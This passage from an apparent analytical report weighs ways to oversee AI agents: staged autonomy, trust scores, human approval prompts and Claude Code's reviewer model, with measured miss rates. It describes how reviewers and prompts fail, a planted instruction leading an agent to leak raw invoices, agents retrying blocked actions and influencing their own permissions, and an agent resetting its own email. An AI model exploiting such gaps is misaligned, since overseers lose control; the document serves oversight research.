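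The level depends on the stakes as well as the trainee's skill. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* lists eight parts of an activity's description, including the risks if the trainee fails, the knowledge and attitudes required, and an expiry date for the trust. *Implementing a logbook on entrustable professional activities in the final year* describes a German pilot in which supervisors regularly let students admit patients with help on call. At three of the four hospitals, however, supervisors would not let students discharge patients on those terms, because patients receive important information about their further treatment at discharge. The level also depends on the circumstances. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a supervisor who might let a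 student take a history alone from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, and raises the question of what should change if the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain.

A person makes the decision, and measured skill is only one factor. According to *It does not have to be either or!*, supervisors usually decide without comprehensive structured observation, and take into account whether a trainee is conscientious, truthful and humble. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* found that supervisors' trust matched students' skill ratings well at the extremes but poorly in between. Of the students whom supervisors trusted to write notes only if someone double-checked everything, 41.4% had a skill rating at or near "advanced".

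The precedent supports granting trust in stages and task by task. It gives less support to using a formula, because supervisors rely on qualities that nobody has reduced to a formula. Shajari adds that professional obligations and the risk of losing their job or reputation also restrain employees, and that agents have no direct equivalent.

### What autonomy levels classify

Engineers have had scales of their own for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. Carmakers use a similar scale for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

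| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves blockers |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

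*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that other scales classify the agent's role or its task performance. A scale based on roles describes only who does what. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow task. We therefore can't judge whether an agent should work at level 4 just from knowing that it does.

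Feng and colleagues make two proposals that come closer to answering this. One is an autonomy certificate, issued by an outside body that tests an agent and sets the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer has to renew the certificate if any of these changes. The other is an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it progressively more help, if needed, until it reaches a chosen success rate. Its level corresponds to the least help it needed.

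This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not what happens when it fails. If the required success rate is 95%, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without help would qualify for level 5, whether its failures are misfiled reports or erased servers.

### When review costs more than it saves

A rule for moving between levels has to include the cost of failure. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets an action wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of having a person review the action. Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. If the reviewer catches every error, review replaces this loss with the cost *c*. On cost alone, the agent should act unreviewed when

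*pL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / *L*.

Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs $10,000. Skipping review then saves money only if the agent's error rate is below 1 in 5,000. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, reviewing them all costs $2,000 a day. Without review, an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions would lose $10,000 a day, so review is well worth the cost. One that errs once in 10,000 actions would lose an average of $1,000 a day, half the cost of reviewing its work.

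If an error costs $50, the required rate is 1 in 25. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions could easily do this job alone, but it should not do the other one alone, which is a good reason to set levels by task. A deployer can also justify more autonomy by reducing the loss from an error, without improving the agent. If backups cut the loss from $10,000 to $100, an error rate just below 1 in 50 is enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a compatible recommendation: standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to risk in fields such as healthcare.

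Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of them, the threshold becomes *c* / (*dL*). With *d* at one half, the agent could act alone at an error rate of 1 in 2,500. A worse reviewer justifies more autonomy because a poor review saves less money, so it is easier to do without. If the remaining losses are unacceptable, the deployer needs a better reviewer or should withhold the permission.

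Shi and colleagues propose a related test for each action. They multiply the trust in the agent's information by the trust in its plan, divide the result by the action's risk, and let the agent proceed if the ratio is high enough. In a middle band the system asks the user, and below that it refuses. If reading a stranger's web page halves the trust in the agent's information, the ratio halves too, so the agent's permissions can change within a single session. But trust and risk have no natural units, and the outcome depends heavily on where someone sets the thresholds. The dollar version has clearer units, but *p* is still hard to know, and establishing a rate as low as 1 in 5,000 takes a great many clean runs. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss would bankrupt the company.

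### Promotion in the Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out rules for moving an agent between levels, with a separate level for each skill. A shop might let its agent answer questions about opening hours by itself while a person still approves every refund.

For a new skill, the agent at first only observes people at work. Once a person authorises it, the agent writes drafts in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next level, its outputs can take effect after a person approves them. At the top level, the agent uses the skill independently, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

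To leave the sandbox or reach the top level, the agent has to meet a set of numerical conditions. The system divides its outputs for a skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ* for each window, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The agent can move up after window *t* if

*ρ*(*W*ₜ) < *ρ*(*W*ₜ₋₃) and *ρ*(*W*ₜ) ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a limit chosen in advance. In other words, the agent must need fewer corrections than it did three windows ago, and few enough in absolute terms. If the deployer has a validated way to score quality, a set proportion of the outputs must also reach an acceptable score. Finally, a person must authorise the promotion, and the system records that decision.

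Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 refund decisions and a 3% limit on corrections. The supervisor corrects 12 decisions in the first window, then 9, then 5, then 2. The final rate of 2% is below both the limit and the first window's 12%, so the agent qualifies, but it doesn't move up until someone signs an authorisation. If its correction rate later rises past a separate demotion threshold, or it meets requests too unlike those it has seen before, the system moves it down automatically. The agent then has to qualify again and get a new authorisation.

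If the formula is taken literally, an agent that needs no corrections from the start can never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent whose rate holds steady at 1% can't be promoted either. A deployer would probably want to drop the improvement condition for an agent that is already well within the limit.

A more serious difficulty is that corrections depend on someone checking the work. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to test the reviewer. The difficulty grows at the top level, where nobody routinely reviews the work. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), which also attaches trust to individual skills, has a useful intermediate level at which the agent acts without approval but a person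 spot-checks a sample, which continues to provide some evidence of how well it performs. The paper does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to another.

In Weber and Taneja's pilot, one model wrote professional advice in response to 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another scored its quality. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system organised an expert's methods and style into reference material. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. These results suggest that the system can improve its outputs and respond to a decline in quality, at least as judged by a model. The pilot did not test promotion, so it doesn't show that an agent which satisfies the formula will be reliable at the next level.

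### Amazon's trust score and Shajari's evidence rules

Amazon's pattern gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts on probation, where it can only read and list data. Above 40 it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions. Above 70 it can execute and modify, and above 90 it has full access with checks only afterwards. To be promoted, an agent must stay above the required score for the whole window, with a margin of 5 points to keep it from moving back and forth between tiers.

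A weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness. An agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 90, enough for the tier that AWS calls "Trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses permissions at once. Rejections by operators also cap the safety score, so if they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, it can't score above 70 for safety. But the overall score still covers the whole agent, so a long run of well-handled support tickets could help it gain the right to modify customer accounts.

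Shajari's design divides an agent's authority into many dimensions instead of using a single score. These include the actions the agent may take, the size of its orders and whether it needs approval, and evidence can widen one without widening the others. The evidence should come from sources the agent doesn't control, such as protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers. A change that permits even one request the agent could not make before can take effect only if the owner's promotion policy allows it, even if the change narrows the agent's authority in other respects.

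The owner also sets a ceiling that no evidence can raise. Zhang and Zhang argue for such a ceiling because the test results and error rates used to promote an agent often come from the same session that would benefit, which gives the agent partial control over its own permissions. Such evidence can still help determine how much of the authority below the ceiling is active.

Shajari tested some of this with a simulated trading agent. In normal markets, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. When market conditions went beyond what the agent's evaluations covered, the system withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. When normal conditions returned, the system restored the agent's authority. In another test, a more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000 on the same evidence. Owners who agree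 completely about an agent's record could therefore still grant it different permissions, because they differ in how much risk they accept.

| Scheme | What has a level | What the designers tested | What they only specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Each skill | Quality of outputs, and recovery after a change of topic | Promotion and demotion |
| AWS | The whole agent | No results reported | The whole pattern |
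| Shajari | Each dimension of authority | Withdrawing and restoring authority in simulated trading | Widening authority beyond its starting point |

All three schemes make it easier to lose permissions than to gain them. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that raised an agent's level after three good scores in a row and lowered it as soon as the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step. When performance collapsed suddenly, this rule cut the agent's authority at once, while a rule that waited for three bad scores before lowering the level took two steps longer. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule almost never reacted, because usually no single drop was large enough. It left the agent with more authority than its score supported for about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, against about 10 for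 the slower rule. The schemes of Weber and Taneja and of AWS avoid this flaw because they compare the agent's record with a fixed threshold, however gradually the record has changed.

The best evidence that graduated autonomy works in practice comes from Malik's network agents. To be promoted, they must spend a minimum period meeting targets for successful repairs, speed, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides. If they fail too often on one category of fault, they lose autonomy for that category. Malik reports that they made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which customers noticed. But the provider also required every action to be reversible and blocked any that could affect too many devices, so fixed limits had already reduced the harm errors could do. Malik doesn't compare the agents with similar ones on fixed permissions, so we can't tell how much the promotion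 rules contributed.

### Can an agent succeed without understanding?

These schemes mostly score whether an agent completed its tasks correctly, which doesn't necessarily show that it understands the consequences of its actions. If every branch in the 2,000 approved deletions was abandoned, the agent could have built that record either by checking whether colleagues were still using each branch or by looking only for old-sounding names. The difference would show only when a branch with an old-sounding name contained someone's current work, and by then an agent that looks only at names might be allowed to delete it without asking.

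Amazon's score would not reliably distinguish them. An agent scores higher if it gives reasons before it acts, but those reasons could leave out the colleague. It also scores higher if it uses tools consistently, so pausing for an unusual check might lower its score.

A supporter of graduated autonomy can reply that the team could gather evidence for each skill separately. The team could treat deleting shared branches as its own skill and require the agent to pass tests in which some branches with old-sounding names are still in use. In those cases, the agent would pass if it asked the maintainer. AWS's pattern already inserts artificial cases into an agent's normal work and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order. One such case could require the agent to look up a branch's latest changes before deleting it. Medicine similarly lists the knowledge and attitudes that an activity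 requires, rather than relying on a count of successful procedures.

This is a good reply when someone has foreseen the consequence and written a test for it. It doesn't help with consequences nobody foresaw, and an agent might learn to look up the latest changes without understanding why they matter. Defining skills more narrowly also leaves less evidence for each. Of the 2,000 deletions, perhaps 30 involved a branch that a colleague might have wanted. If losing such a branch costs $10,000, 30 correct decisions are far too few to establish an error rate below 1 in 5,000. The maintainer could still let the agent delete branches that nobody has touched for a year and continue to review the rest, but that relies on a fixed rule to separate the two groups.

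## Human approval of consequential actions

Human approval can cover the actions that no rule clearly allows or forbids. For example, a maintainer might let an agent delete long-untouched branches on its own but require approval for all other deletions. Unlike graduated autonomy, this doesn't require anyone to know how reliable the agent is.

### Why leave the decision to a person?

A person often knows things that the agent cannot find out. The maintainer may remember that a colleague on parental leave plans to return to a branch that nobody has touched for eight months. The agent could check the date of the last change, understand exactly what deletion does, and still be wrong to delete the branch. A person can also answer for the decision. If the branch turns out to matter, the colleague can ask the maintainer why it is gone, and the maintainer has a reason to take more care next time.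 Approval works only if the harness sends the request to the right person. Ash, the agent that reset its own email, twice asked for confirmation from someone who had no right to give it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for human control. They rank agents on five levels by how much the model decides. At the fourth, the model chooses which tools to use, when and how, but people decide which tools exist. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. They then consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous agent can help with more kinds of task. The risks to privacy, security and safety also grow, partly because steps that look safe one at a time can combine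 to cause harm. Up to the fourth level, developers can limit these risks by controlling the code an agent can reach, but they lose that control once the agent writes its own. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify losing that control, and prefer systems in which people keep some of it.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

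This argument supports a human veto more directly than it supports approval of every step. A coding agent that runs its own scripts inside a sandbox arguably stays within constraints set in advance, so it need not count as fully autonomous even if it never asks permission. Risk rises with autonomy, but the benefit may still outweigh the risk for a particular task. The people who caught the false alarm had a second source of information to check it against, which a person who sees only a command and two buttons lacks.

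### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

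The article requires prior human confirmation in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, the ability to step in may be enough, though stopping an agent does not recall an email it has already sent.

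According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. An agent that tidies code or books restaurants would normally fall outside both groups.

### Which actions do products reserve for the user?

Coding agents have usually asked users to approve commands. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. The user could approve once or tell it to stop asking about commands of that kind. Anthropic has since made a reviewer model the default on most plans, but users can switch back to approval prompts.

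Agents that operate a web browser more often ask for approval before actions with particular consequences, such as spending money. The table compares the rules for three of these agents.

| Action | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Google: Gemini in Chrome | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Asks first | Hands the final step to the user | Never does it |
| Creating an account | Asks first | Hands it to the user | Never does it |
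| Sending a message | Asks first | Asks first | Depends on the user's chosen mode |
| Deleting data | Asks first | Asks first | Never deletes permanently |
| Entering a password | User types it into a secure form or the site itself | Asks to use saved passwords | Asks before entering sensitive information |

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent generally asks the user for approval before doing anything that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or similar commitment. By default, the agent also asks before visiting a new website, but permission to visit a site does not cover consequential actions there. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that the agent asks just before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task. It also says that instructions on a website can't count as approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT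 agent* describes an earlier product with a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists more actions that require confirmation, including submitting forms, scheduling events and opening sites with sensitive health or financial data. Google also tells users that they are responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

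Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. The user can approve each action, let an automatic check review actions, or skip approval. The automatic check is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In every mode, the agent must ask before it changes permission settings or grants another service access, and some actions are prohibited. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, must get the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes files.

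Some of these confirmations depend on the agent understanding what it is about to do, and others do not. The news site 9to5Google reports that, for Google's agent, Chrome checks each address against a fixed list of sensitive sites, which does not require the agent's judgement. Before making a purchase or sending a message, however, the agent "will try to pause", so the user is asked only if the agent recognises that the next click is consequential. An agent that mistakes a "Reserve" button for a link to more search results may book the room without asking.

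### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of how people use these controls. It draws on whole sessions of Claude Code and on 998,481 separate tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so Claude classified them.

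People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

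That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions follows from the controls. Someone who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may set harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most interruptions therefore seem to be meant to get the work right, and they are little evidence of whether anyone would stop a dangerous command in time.

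In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement also doesn't necessarily mean that the person approved the action. Apparent involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 calls. The proportion will vary widely between jobs. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a long series of small file edits adds many harmless calls. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible steps far more often. The estimate is also uncertain because Claude judged each call separately and could not reliably tell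 real actions from tests.

Claude Code also paused on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be pausing at the right moments. Establishing whether it does requires a separate kind of test.

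### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

In its post on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them. But if nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too.

Two reviewers can approve the same share of requests even if only one of them stops the dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, one reviewer might reject all 10, along with 60 harmless requests that she would rather handle differently, while another might reject 70 harmless requests and approve every dangerous one. Both would have approved 93% of the requests.

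Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate for permission prompts had reached 97%, yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They do push back when the question seems worth considering, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

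*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without approval prompts, typically to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. One user approved an ordinary-looking command to run a setup script, and so authorised whatever code the script contained. The reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers prevented it.

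To tell whether reviewers are careless or the requests are harmless, someone has to know which requests are dangerous and count how many of those the reviewers reject. The simplest way to do this is to plant dangerous requests among the real ones.

### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

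Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was preparing to replace prompts as the default. The testers were also in a test environment where mistakes would not harm them, and people guarding their own files might read more closely. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have already been faster clickers. Even if the real catch rate were several times higher, people would still approve most dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

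In the earlier example, where a review costs $2 and an error costs $10,000, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors saves money if the agent errs more than about once in 680 actions. The threshold would be once in 5,000 if the reviewer caught every error.

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the reviewer cannot tell from the prompt that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

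Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
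| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest prompts approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests.

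These results also show that an acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well people catch unsafe requests. If 1% of requests were unsafe and people judged them as the first group did, they would accept 91.3% of all requests, including more than half of the unsafe ones. If they caught every unsafe request and accepted harmless ones at the same rate as before, they would accept 90.8% of all requests, only half a percentage point less.

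People did better in a third experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required. Their decisions depended on the action. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some approvals of actions beyond the task may not have been mistakes, since a person can reasonably decide on the spot to accept an offer of travel insurance.

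The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is likely due in part to how often something was wrong. Yan's participants saw a questionable action every two or three prompts, described in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session of technical ones. Real users of coding agents are in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers. Most of the requests they see are probably harmless, which explains much of the 93% and why people stop reading.

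### Fewer prompts and better ones

If too many prompts cause the inattention, asking less often might help. Yan tested a version of this by letting 35 other people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most of the decisions for later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Overall, the share of out-of-scope actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

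Yan's experiment does not show why. People who had just written rules may have assumed the assistant was already following them. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. But the result counts against the idea that people will judge each request more carefully simply because they receive fewer requests.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiments support that view for routine commands, but they provide less evidence about rare, high-stakes decisions that the reviewer has time to investigate. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

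A useful prompt would give the maintainer context for the deletion command and its pattern of names. It could quote the original request to clean up old branches, then state that the command will remove 12 branches from the shared server, that a colleague changed two of them this week, and that no other copy of those two exists. A maintainer could judge that in seconds, but software has to work out those facts first, preferably without relying on the agent's own account. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of 120 planned violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in the prompts for the rest.

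## Review of each action by a second model

A reviewer model could use the same facts to decide in the maintainer's place, and its reviews would not become less careful after fifty prompts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, now all offer such a model.

### Why judge an action in context?

A written rule often can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones, because the same command can be either. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which describes Cursor's reviewer, gives the example of a command that runs a script, where the effect depends entirely on what the script contains. A rule that allows the command allows anything someone might put in the script, but forbidding it stops a lot of ordinary work. Similarly, uploading code to a server is routine if it goes to the team's private repository, but leaks the code if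 the repository is public.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI has a separate reviewer weigh these circumstances instead of the main agent. The agent is trained to complete the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Developers can also test and improve a separate reviewer more easily.

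But the reviewer is also a language model, so this approach lacks the main advantage of fixed limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some fixed limits around their reviewers, though the limits differ.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic's current documentation describes six modes for Claude Code, which differ in what the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
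| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder, and asks about most other things |
| Plan | Investigates and proposes changes, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Works without routine prompts while a reviewer model checks its riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Does only what the user has approved in advance or what needs no approval |
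| Bypass permissions | Does almost anything without a check |

Users can also write rules for particular commands. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, even the last.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and announced on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In late October it began making the mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Manual is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for unattended scripts. In those scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.

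### Three tiers and a two-stage reviewer

In auto mode, most actions never reach the reviewer. The first tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, along with commands the user has chosen to allow. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip review.

The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, except for edits to certain protected files, because the user can inspect them later through version control. In the third tier, the reviewer model judges nearly everything else: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of sub-agents. The first two tiers are fixed rules based on an action's type and location.

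The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. This saves time and money because most actions need only the short answer.

The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the script does. It must also treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a repair.

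The reviewer then applies more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unfamiliar code or services, bypass review, or affect other people's work. These rules largely overlap with the five questions about an action. For example, the agent may delete the exact computing jobs it created earlier in the session, but not by using a pattern that could also match a colleague's jobs. To decide where the agent is acting, the reviewer trusts the working folder and the servers already linked to it, and treats everything else as external unless someone has listed it as trusted.

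These rules are policy choices, and Anthropic has changed some of them. In March, the defaults blocked an agent from uploading changes directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow this, although the reviewer still checks the content for secrets.

### What the reviewer is shown

In Anthropic's original design, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs.

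Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and the reviewer might accept that claim. An attacker's planted instructions would enter through tool output, so leaving it out protects the reviewer from them. The reviewer usually doesn't need the agent's reasons to block an attempt to send passwords to a stranger's website.

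The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool output. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages are its main evidence of authorisation, which probably explains why it became too strict without them.

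With this restricted view, the reviewer can miss actions based on a guess. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that ID in a reliable list, picked the job with the most similar name, or made the ID up. The reviewer can't tell which, because it hasn't seen the list.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and sends the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also receives information on whether an upload would go to a public or private repository, and it can read the project's file of standing instructions. This resembles the better approval prompt for a human reviewer, in which software supplies the facts about what the action would do.

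The agent still reads tool output, so a separate scanner checks it first for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. Sub-agents need further checks because their orders come from the main agent but would look to a reviewer like a user's request. The reviewer therefore judges the task before the sub-agent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its work as a whole. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the sub-agent's report, with a warning attached.

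### What happens after a block

In the branch example, the agent can list the branches without review, but the command to delete them goes to the reviewer. Anthropic says the reviewer would block it. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the decision. It might offer to delete only finished branches on the user's laptop, or ask which ones the user meant.

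After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to miss a dangerous action. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer will probably give similar answers about similar commands, but repeated attempts at the same result are still a good reason to involve a person.

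The user can approve a blocked action, with some exceptions. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

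| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is the most important figure and the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval is valid only if the 52 cases are typical. They include only actions that somebody noticed, and the reviewer could do better or worse on the others.

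More reasoning in the second stage made the reviewer more permissive. This stage cuts unnecessary blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. The miss rate for overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17%, so the second stage accounts for more than half of those that get through.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, the full reviewer would stop 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones. More than four-fifths of its blocks would be mistakes, but after most of these mistakes the agent would only have to try again.

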